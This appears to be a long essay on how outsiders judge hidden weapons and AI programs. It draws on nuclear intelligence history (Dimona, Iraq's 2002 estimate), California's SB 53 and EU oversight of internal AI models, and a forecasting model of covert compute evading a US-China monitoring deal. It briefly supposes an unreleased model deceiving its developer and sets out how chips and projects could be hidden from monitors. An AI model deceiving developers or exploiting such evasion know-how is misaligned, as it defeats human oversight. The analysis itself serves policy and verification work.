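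The essay and its comments also discuss whether anyone would believe a whistleblower. The author pointed out that the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that one more claim might make little difference. A commenter replied that an employee could bring internal papers, messages or records of the model at work, which made the author somewhat more optimistic. The commenter also suggested that false leaks might make a true one harder to believe.

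So far, events have not followed the secret scenario. Anthropic announced that its research was accelerating, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, and METR was given access. But if the Axios sources are right, the essay's assumption that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones no longer looks safe. METR also published its assessment 85 days after starting work, so if an acceleration took only a few months, a similar study might not appear until the acceleration was nearly over.

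### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific American law on internal models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Most of the information it requires about internal use goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public.

| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it |
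|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public |
| A report on each new model, at or before release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | The state, in confidence |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, including whether internal use was involved | The state |

Developers must submit the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists cannot obtain them that way. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly account of the incidents, but only in anonymised and combined form, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, notes that the company must explain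 the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal models public, but legislators removed that provision, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause harm. If an unreleased model defaced a website without injuring anyone, that might therefore not count as a critical incident, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

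The law requires each company's framework to cover internal use but lets the company write its own commitments. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for having no binding commitments on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

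The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission a safety report on each of their most advanced models when they put it on the European market, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also covers risks during development, but the act's duties generally depend on a model reaching the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own internal work may fall outside them. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

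In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but did not release it to the public, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, unlike SB 53, is not legally binding.

Whistleblower protection is limited too. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they go to the press. Legislators removed contractors from this protection. European law goes further. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect someone who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

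## How accurate outside assessments have been

Most of the evidence needed to check outsiders' judgements of unreleased AI models is still private. The public record on nuclear weapons is much longer, because governments have opened many intelligence archives and several countries have revealed what they built.

Bollfrass used such archives to compare American, British, West German and East German agencies. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the German agencies' estimates were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. The agencies' records are far better than their reputations. Bollfrass points out that inquiries and news investigations expose failures and seldom measure how often analysts are right.

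The comparison comes from his 2017 Princeton doctoral dissertation, *The Half-Lives of Others*. His article does not say what counted as an estimate or what made one correct, and both choices can greatly change the measured accuracy. For example, if ten of 100 countries have a program and an agency answers "no program" for all 100, it is right 90% of the time without detecting any program, and all its errors are underestimates.

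### Scoring the easy cases

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, used an explicit rule to score a narrower set of judgments, those American intelligence made about other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. A prediction counted as correct if analysts gave an event odds above 50% and it happened within the period they specified, usually ten years, or if they gave it odds below 50% and it did not. Miller left out 54 statements that were too vague to score because they used words like "could" or "might". Close to 80% of the other 199 were correct.

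The online appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation" separates predictions that a country would go nuclear from predictions that it would not, so readers can calculate how well someone would have done by always predicting "no".

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when predicting "yes" | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Correct when predicting "no" | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| Correct overall | 49% | 87% |
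| Score for always predicting "no" | 58% | 64% |

In the late 1950s, the analysts did worse than someone who always said no. They did much better in the 1960s, so easy cases explain much, but not all, of the 87%. The claims they treated as certain also became more reliable. Six of 14 turned out to be true in 1957–58, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

The errors also shifted from mostly overestimates to mostly underestimates. In 1957–58, 18 of the 22 mistakes were predictions of nuclear programs that did not follow. In 1960–66, only eight of 21 were. In the other 13, analysts had said a program would not happen, and it did. This fits Bollfrass's finding that underestimates have dominated since the 1960s, although 13 to eight is far below ten to one. His count also includes estimates of how far a program had progressed, which analysts can underestimate even when they know the program exists.

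Miller thinks the agencies improved because they learned from their early failures. Satellites are a less likely reason. The first American spy satellites arrived just before the improvement, but predictions improved most for countries the satellites didn't focus on, such as West Germany and Japan. The satellites did target Israel, and assessments of Israel became less accurate.

### A study that found the opposite

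In *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examine American assessments of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They conclude that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. In *Weapons grade*, a magazine profile of Montgomery, Koch reports that the United States overestimated nine of the 16 programs, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran.

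The two studies measure different things. Montgomery and Mount count each country once, however many estimates analysts wrote about it. They include only states thought to have sought a bomb, which excludes countries that analysts could easily rule out. Their cases go back to Germany in the 1940s, whereas Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio covers only the 1960s onward. An agency could therefore be right in most of its reports and still have exaggerated most of the serious programs at some point.

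Montgomery and Mount mainly blame policy for the errors. Montgomery's example is North Korea, where American warnings about uranium enrichment became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations got worse. When Koch's article appeared in 2010, the enrichment claim looked dubious to Montgomery. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The visit did not show what North Korea had in 2002, but it made the old warnings seem considerably more credible. The timing is also hard to interpret, because intelligence about enrichment was one of the reasons relations got worse.

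The studies agree that errors follow patterns, and that analysts' expectations can matter more than how much they collect. Bollfrass's article on India and Argentina, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, concludes that agencies habitually inflated the risk only when they expected an arms race, and that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make them more accurate. East Germany is an extreme case. According to Bollfrass's *Blinded by Belief*, its foreign intelligence service had spectacular sources in West Germany, but its analysts had to interpret everything through communist ideology and formed a distorted picture of West German nuclear ambitions.

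### What made programs easier to judge

Besides his finding on imports, Bollfrass identifies three things that affected accuracy.

Analysts did worse on larger and more complex programs, especially those that also produced nuclear energy. A big program leaves more traces, but a country with a large civil nuclear industry has an innocent explanation for most of them, which raises the false-alarm rate.

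Outside assessments were more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspection rules. Bollfrass argues that even inspectors who only check nuclear material accounts at declared sites make secret work much harder to hide. That may be true, but governments with nothing to hide are also more willing to accept strict inspections, so some of these countries were probably easy to judge anyway. Iraq before 1991 was an exception, because it accepted IAEA inspections while hiding a nuclear weapons program.

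Formal commitments also helped, although analysts did not take them at face value. They looked at which restrictions a government refused to accept, since a refusal suggested which options it wanted to keep. Open statements of ambition were of limited use. Pakistan and North Korea were fairly open about wanting nuclear weapons, but American intelligence still underestimated their ability to build them.

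### How the United States missed Dimona

Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, began exploring a nuclear weapons option in 1955. In October 1957 France secretly agreed to supply a large reactor, and by 1958 work had begun at Dimona in the Negev desert. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Israel was also openly buying a small research reactor from an American company for a site at Soreq, which helped disguise the larger project.

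*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) uses declassified documents to show that American officials had several chances to discover the project earlier.

| Date | Clue | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | The head of Israel's atomic energy commission told the American embassy about plans for an "experimental" reactor | Analysts assumed he meant Soreq, and officials filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy |
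| June 1959 | Norway's foreign ministry told an American atomic energy official about the heavy water sale | The memo did not get past middle-ranking staff, and senior officials first saw it in December 1960 |
| July 1960 | An employee of the company building Soreq said the French were building a 60-megawatt reactor near Beersheba | The report took weeks to reach nuclear specialists, and the request for more information in October had only "routine" priority |

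The first two clues were much stronger together. The Soreq reactor used ordinary water, so anyone who had seen both reports could have asked why Israel needed heavy water. Nobody asked, because the reports were in different places. People had completed McGrew's first two steps by noticing the evidence and writing it down, but it did not reach the analysts who needed it.

In September 1960 the American ambassador flew near the Dimona site in a helicopter and asked what it was. His host, Israeli treasury official Addy Cohen, said it was a textile plant. Cohen later recalled that he had made this up on the spot, thinking of his wife's relative who had designed a textile plant in Dimona. Other Israelis described the site as an agricultural experiment station. In Paris, a French atomic energy official denied that his agency was helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The denial was literally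 true, since the Dimona reactor was not meant to generate power.

Israel's explanations for the site soon lost credibility. American military attachés photographed it, and the reactor's dome was plainly visible. In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear staff than its declared plans required. At one institute, someone mentioned, to the dismay of Gomberg's guide, that they expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg concluded that Israel was building a large secret reactor that could make plutonium for weapons. When American officials showed him their photographs, he saw that the reactor closely resembled a French plutonium reactor at Marcoule.

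On 8 December 1960 a Special National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". It cited the remote site and the secrecy as strong evidence. Eight days later France's foreign minister admitted that his country had helped build a copy of the Marcoule plant. Ben-Gurion then acknowledged the reactor but told parliament it was for peaceful research.

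The agencies investigated why they had taken so long and blamed poor information sharing and follow-up. Others have suspected that officials sympathetic to Israel withheld reports, or that President Eisenhower preferred not to know. The misfiled report and the lost memo look like ordinary disorganization rather than a conspiracy. It is still unclear, though, what American spy planes had photographed at Dimona and who saw the pictures. Cohen and Burr think the delay mattered a great deal because early American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

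### Eight visits to the wrong rooms

Finding Israel's reactor at Dimona did not reveal the most sensitive part of the site, a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. The reactor could not supply a bomb without a separation plant. At a White House meeting on 19 December 1960, the president's science adviser doubted that Dimona had a military purpose because nobody was sure it would have one. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission replied that Israel would hardly do only "part of the job".

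Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a December 1960 report in which a committee of nuclear experts from American intelligence agencies correctly stated that Israel's project included a plutonium separation plant. This is the only known American intelligence report of the time to include that finding, and later estimates left the question open until the late 1960s. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* calls it a mystery that this conclusion disappeared, unless officials had restricted it to very few people.

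American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969 and never found the underground plant. According to Al Majalla, the Israelis spent weeks before each visit making the site look like a research centre. They finished the plant by 1965 and were making weapon-grade plutonium by 1966. The scientists who visited in those years reported no sign of weapons work, although in 1966 they raised the possibility of a hidden plant. Other reasons for suspicion included Israel's secret purchase of 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, according to an account reproduced by Jewish Virtual Library.

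In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the separation plant was finished or nearly finished, and that Israel could be six to eight weeks from a bomb. State Department analysts found some of this plausible and wanted the next visiting team to look into it. It is not known whether the team saw the analysts' memo. The team visited in April and reported, "There is no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction". Within weeks, as war approached, Israel had assembled two or three nuclear devices.

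The eight failed searches were much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would have been. If each had a separate 30% chance of finding the plant, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 94%. If the same hosts hid the same entrance in the same way each time, the chance may have stayed close to 30%. The visitors' confidence should have depended on how freely they could move around the site, and their Israeli hosts had prepared what they saw.

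Other countries did no better. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, also by Bollfrass, recounts that as late as 1985 West German intelligence said it had no proof of an Israeli weapon. In 1988 East German military intelligence announced that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but this did not convince the country's other intelligence service. British analysts came closer, writing in 1965 that Israel could test a bomb no earlier than the end of 1966, but that its leaders would probably try to manage without nuclear weapons for as long as possible. The date was good, but the judgement about Israel's leaders is much harder to mark right or wrong, since Israel assembled its devices in a crisis and has never acknowledged having any. A score such as 90% depends on many decisions like this.

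### Estimates of AI training

Outsiders often estimate a model's *training compute*, the total number of operations used to train it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do.

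An outsider can estimate the computation used in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed for 90 days would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But an outsider who has found a data centre usually knows only how many chips it could hold, and assuming that one run used the whole site can only raise the estimate. If the developer used a third of the chips for the training run and the rest for experiments or for serving customers, the run would have taken about 10²⁶ operations. The estimate would then be three times too high even if the chip count were correct.

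An analyst can also estimate how much computation a model used from its test results, by checking how much earlier models needed to get the same results. This estimate will be too high if algorithms have improved. If developers need only a third as much computation each year for the same result, a comparison with last year's models will give an estimate three times too high. Kaplan's remark about algorithms suggests that this could be a large part of the problem, although it does not show how much each method contributed.

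The satellite-based estimates of data centres could still be right despite the correction, because a site's capacity and the computation used for one model are different quantities. But the correction suggests that analysts should treat a developer's known capacity as an upper limit on a training run and give a wide range below it. They should also be careful about assuming that a very capable model must have needed a very large site. That would be the reverse of the error in Libya, where analysts inferred too much capability from equipment.

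Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure, and the figure matters legally because California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the company is now publicly traded and would take a serious risk by publishing a false number. Its statement is probably good evidence about its own models and much weaker evidence about those of other companies, which may train theirs differently.

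### Programs that nobody found

Researchers score every assessment in this record against what was discovered later. When they mark a judgement of "no program" as correct, they mean that no program has come to light since.

Fuhrmann's list of 253 plants has the same limit. Even a count of the secret ones would be approximate, because the "secret" label also covers doubtful cases. The list dates each plant's construction and operation, but working out how long a plant stayed secret also requires the date when outsiders recognised it.

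The plants described earlier stayed hidden for very different periods. American intelligence identified the Dimona reactor after roughly two years of construction. Tarmiya stayed hidden for about five years, from the start of construction in 1986 until inspectors understood what it was in 1991. The Soviet centrifuges at Novouralsk stayed hidden for at least seven years. These examples probably understate how long plants stay hidden, because they include only plants that have been discovered. A plant begun 30 years ago that will stay hidden for another 10 can't be counted yet.

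In 1976 the CIA saw no convincing evidence that South Africa was developing nuclear weapons. A year later, however, American analysts judged that the country's program could be delayed but not stopped. President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that South Africa had built six bombs and then destroyed them. Without that announcement, historians might still disagree about whether the bombs had existed.

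Richelson describes a later dispute over whether South Africa had declared all its bomb material to the IAEA in 1991. No evidence of deception has emerged since majority rule began. This lack of evidence is more meaningful than in most cases because the new government controlled the old one's records and had little reason to protect its secrets.

Undiscovered programs can lower an agency's detection rate much more than its overall accuracy. Suppose an agency assesses 100 countries, ten of which are known to have had programs. It identifies eight of the ten and raises no false alarms, so it appears to be right about 98% of the countries and to have detected 80% of the programs. If three more countries had programs that nobody has ever found, its overall accuracy falls only to 95%, but its detection rate falls to 62% (eight of 13). An analyst needs the detection rate to judge how strongly a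 failed search suggests that no program exists.

A fairer test would use countries that opened their records for reasons unrelated to any suspicion about weapons, such as the collapse of a government. Researchers could then check "no program" judgements as carefully as judgements that a program existed. Few such countries exist, and a government about to fall may burn its files.

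## Combining evidence when some of it may be planted

Analysts usually judge a program from several reports that come through different channels, and combining them badly can do more damage than any single bad report. Two common mistakes are counting the same information twice and trusting a channel that somebody else controls. American intelligence made versions of both in its 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

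### Multiplying likelihood ratios

When channels are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

**posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3**

Suppose an analyst gives a site a 10% chance of housing a secret program. A satellite then detects unexplained heat (likelihood ratio 4), trade records show suspicious purchases (ratio 3), and an insider says the site is making weapons material (ratio 5). The prior odds are 1:9 and the three ratios multiply to 60, so the posterior odds are 60:9, a probability of about 87%. The numbers in this and the section's other worked examples are illustrative.

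Now suppose the insider only repeats what he has heard about the purchases. Once the analyst knows about the purchases, the insider's report is equally likely with or without a program, so its ratio is 1. The other two ratios multiply to 12, and the probability of a program is about 57%.

Two good channels should often agree, since both respond to the same program, so agreement alone is not a sign of dependence. The analyst has to assume first that the program exists, and then that it does not, and ask each time whether one report makes the other more likely. If it does, the second report needs a new ratio:

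**ratio of the second report = P(second, given the first and a program) / P(second, given the first and no program)**

Often nobody knows whether a source is repeating someone else. Suppose there is an even chance that the insider is an echo, who would repeat the purchase story whether or not the program exists. Otherwise he has his own knowledge and would report a real program 50% of the time and a non-existent one 10% of the time. His report is then (0.5 + 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.4, times as likely if the program is real, and the final probability is 65%. That is much closer to the 57% for a certain echo than to the 87% for a source certain to have his own knowledge, because a real witness often stays quiet while an echo always reports.

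Physical traces can also be dependent. Suppose heat appears at 80% of real sites and 20% of innocent ones, and suspicious purchases at 60% and 20%. If the innocent sites with heat are the same chemical works that buy the suspicious goods, 20% of innocent sites show both traces, rather than the 4% expected if the traces were independent. Real sites show both 48% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the pair is then 2.4 instead of 12, which is lower than the ratio of 4 for heat alone. An analyst should therefore check whether a single innocent explanation could account for all the traces before multiplying their ratios.

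### Planted evidence

These errors are honest ones, but people also manufacture evidence. Let *d* be the chance that somebody would plant a particular report if there were no program, and *f* the chance of an honest false alarm. Then:

**ratio = detection probability / [d + (1 − d) × f]**

The top of this fraction cannot exceed 1 and the bottom cannot be less than *d*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*d*. For example, a leaked contract might turn up for 90% of real programs and, by honest error, for only 0.1% of innocent sites. Its ratio is 900 if nobody could have forged it. With a 5% chance of forgery (*d* = 0.05), the ratio drops to about 18, and even a flawless contract could not exceed 20.

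The operator of a real program may plant evidence of innocence, which similarly limits how much weight a reassuring report deserves. If the hosts at a site hiding a program had an 80% chance of staging a convincing tour, a clean visit should lower the odds of a program by at most 20%. The American scientists who toured Dimona should have been reassured very little by what they saw.

A crude channel that the operator cannot control may therefore be worth more than a detailed one that it can:

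| Channel | Detection probability | Honest false-alarm rate | Chance of planting if there is no program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's documents | 90% | 0.1% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Heat sensor | 60% | 5% | Close to 0 | 12 |

Collecting more evidence from a channel the operator controls does not help much. Someone who can forge one document can usually forge ten, so ten together still have a likelihood ratio of at most 5. A second sensor of a different kind that the operator also cannot control would multiply the odds again.

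In 1995 the CIA's director, John Deutch, acknowledged that the agency had passed on dozens of reports from Soviet and Russian agents it knew or suspected were controlled by the KGB, often without warning readers. Readers who were not warned did not know to give the reports less weight. Deutch thought the reports had helped sustain the American view of the Soviet Union as a credible military and technological opponent.

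### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, American senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. US intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks. It said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it.

The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and had given up its biological program in the mid-1990s. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the presidential commission that also reviewed the intelligence on Libya both investigated the failure.

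The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of them, each 81 millimetres wide and made of a very strong alloy. The authorities seized a shipment in Jordan that summer. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. United Nations rules barred Iraq from importing such tubes because they could be used in centrifuges, and Iraq was paying a high price for unusually precise ones.

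Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tube walls were more than three millimetres thick, far too thick for a good rotor. Iraq had also used tubes of the same width and alloy for years as casings for an artillery rocket. But the Army's experts on ground weapons, who should have known about such rockets, said the tubes were very unlikely to be meant for them. The estimate adopted the CIA's view. The Department of Energy dissented about the tubes but still thought Iraq was rebuilding its program, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both points.

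### Curveball and the repeated reports

The biological judgement relied mainly on Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He said he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that could make germ weapons. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, but it passed on his claims, and the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about 100 reports based on them. Only one American official met him before the war, and thought he might have a hangover. Satellite images showed a wall where Curveball said the trucks drove in and out, but analysts explained the wall as Iraqi deception. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

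Other sources seemed to support him. One was a defector supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared the defector a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his original report, and the estimate used it. Another source provided a single report and later retracted it.

Reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger also looked better supported than they were. Starting in late 2001, Italian intelligence sent Washington several reports that drew on the same set of forged documents. The estimate mentioned the uranium but did not include it among its main judgements. The IAEA received copies of the documents in February 2003 and exposed the forgery within weeks. One letter from 2000 bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The British government made a similar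 claim and has always said it had other evidence.

Repetition also affected the judgement about Iraq's chemical weapons, though less obviously. Analysts saw more and more tanker trucks in satellite images of suspected weapons depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. The commission found that the United States had started photographing the sites more often, so some of the increase in sightings came from taking more pictures. The trucks could also have been there for ordinary reasons, such as fighting fires.

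The president's daily briefings made the problem worse. According to the commission, they covered the subject so often, and under such alarming headlines, that a few sources looked like many.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 but kept too few records to prove it. It also lied about its biological program until 1995, so by 2002 its denials had little value as evidence, even when they were true.

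Saddam had a reason to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction. He kept his own commanders uncertain too, and some were shocked when he told them, shortly before the war, that Iraq had none. So even a well-placed general who privately told a foreign spy that another unit had chemical shells might have been honestly mistaken.

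The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Iraq was bluffing. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraqi leaders feared punishment for admitting past violations and had trouble getting their own officials to cooperate with inspectors. Both explanations may be partly true. Either way, Iraq's evasiveness was weaker evidence of a hidden program than it seemed. If Iraq had a 90% chance of obstructing inspectors with a program and a 60% chance without one, obstruction would multiply the odds of a program by only 1.5.

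### Which errors the formulas would have exposed

To apply the formula to the tubes, we need the probability that Iraq would have ordered them without a nuclear program. Iraq was making rockets in either case. If the rocket factory had a 90% chance of placing such an order, and a centrifuge program would independently have had a 20% chance of placing one, the probability of an order was 92% with a program and 90% without. The ratio is 1.02, so the tubes, which dominated the debate, should hardly have changed anyone's opinion.

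The limit on planted evidence matters most in the case of Curveball. If there was a 10% chance that an asylum seeker would invent such a story, everything he said could together multiply the odds by at most 10. An analyst who treated just ten of his reports as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, would have multiplied the odds by 1,024. The same limit applies to the Niger documents, however many agencies passed them on.

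The formulas would not have corrected the prior. Iraq had run secret programs before 1991 and lied about them, so high initial suspicion was reasonable. An analyst who started at 80% and saw new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have finished at 86%, still wrongly believing that a program probably existed. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, similarly concluded that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the truth.

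Being less certain would have mattered because better evidence was about to arrive. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections before the war without finding any stockpiles. If those inspections had a 70% chance of finding a real program, the 86% estimate should have fallen to 64%. But officials who were already sure could treat the failure as more proof that Iraq was good at hiding things, much as Earl Warren had treated the lack of sabotage in 1942.

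### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, designed a method for analysts who settle on one explanation too early. He called it the analysis of competing hypotheses and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including evidence that should exist but is missing.
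3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Work across each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each explanation.
4. Revise the explanations and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Judge each explanation mainly by the evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and whether those items could be wrong or planted.
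7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the ones that did badly.
8. List future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

A simple table for the Iraqi tubes might look like this:

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong alloy | Consistent | Consistent |
| Secretive purchasing | Consistent | Consistent |
| Unusual precision | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent |
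| Walls over 3 mm thick | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Same width and alloy as existing rockets | Inconsistent, unless by coincidence | Consistent |

An analyst who collected only evidence for the centrifuge theory would have the first three rows and feel confident. But comparing how likely each row's evidence is under each explanation shows that the first two rows have a likelihood ratio near 1.

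The method omits parts of Bayes' rule. It has no separate place for the base rate, and an analyst who counts inconsistencies may treat a minor oddity as equal to a fatal objection. The table also doesn't show when two rows come from the same source. If Curveball's reports had been entered separately, the table would have appeared to hold a lot of evidence, even though those rows all came from one person.

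### Does the method improve judgement?

Controlled tests have been discouraging. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues published an experiment in which 24 people studied the causes of an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method made participants less likely to favour evidence for their initial theory, but only if they had no experience of intelligence analysis.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in the method. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, using statistics about each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. The trained group was no more accurate than the untrained group, and its probabilities were less consistent. Accuracy improved when the researchers adjusted the answers to make them consistent, and also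 when they averaged several analysts' answers.

In a second paper on these analysts, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) found that those trained in the method did not follow all its steps, and that the evidence on whether it reduced bias was mixed. A short exercise with tidy statistics is also very different from months of work on Iraq, where thinking of the right explanation may be the hardest part. Still, an agency that wants better probabilities has more reason to average independent estimates than to rely on the table. The table may be more useful as a record that colleagues can challenge.

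### A model of hidden AI projects

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China. Under the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, until 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Since neither side would trust the other, the deal depends on how much computing capacity a cheating country could hide.

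A supplement to Plan A estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a reader who quotes the result in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The model gives an 80% chance that the true figure is within this range. It assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

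The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The model's median in July was 1.5 million. One of the project's members said this did not yet account for the chance of detection, so it is not an estimate of the size of a project that would stay hidden.

The estimate starts with locating chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the others can be traced through manufacturers' customer records. Together these methods are supposed to account for 98.5% of existing chips. In a summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that countries could declare.

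When a second channel is used to look for what the first one missed, the share still hidden is the product of the shares each one misses. If 90% of chips were in obvious sites and records traced 85% of the rest, 1.5% would remain hidden (10% × 15%). But someone who hides a building will probably also falsify the paperwork. If records traced only half of the chips outside the obvious sites, 5% would remain hidden. A low estimate of hidden chips therefore depends on records being reliable for the chips that someone is trying to conceal.

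The next part of the model is how quickly a hidden project could advance. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in computing capacity makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The project expects a hidden effort to have about 30 times less capacity than the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, the explosion would be about 14 times slower:

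**30^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ 14**

Progress that would have taken a year would then take about 14 years, or anywhere from 6 to 22 using the ends of Larsen's interval. This fits Alexander's statement that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Taking detection and speed together, the team estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040. It estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal itself will have collapsed or badly weakened by then. By the team's own estimates, then, the plan is less likely to fail because of hidden chips than because the deal collapses or weakens.

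### The authors' doubts

Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

Two of the open questions could undermine the model's emphasis on chips. A hidden project might steal a finished AI model, or train its own on a better one's answers, a technique called distillation. Either would let it skip much of the work that takes years in the model. The AI Futures Project's confidence that no hidden project would survive until 2040 also relies partly on detection methods it hopes will be invented, including reliable lie detectors and ways to audit an AI system without exposing private data.

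Present-day figures suggest that 1.4% may be too low for the top of the range. *How to Catch a GPU* expects about a million of 20.2 million chips, or 5%, to remain unaccounted for, and says it is "hard to estimate from public information" what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all their methods. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling to China, about 466,000 physical chips (660,000 H100-equivalents), is 2.3% of the same 20.2 million. Neither figure refutes the model, because most unaccounted-for chips are not hidden, and the smuggling took several years under much weaker controls. But they show how much the estimate depends on governments carrying out the plan's policies well.

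### What critics say

On 5 December 2026, a day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, backslashN argued on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that this was bad news for any agreement based on monitoring computing capacity. The arithmetic supports the concern, since even 200,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of the model's range, could do 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks at 40% of full speed.

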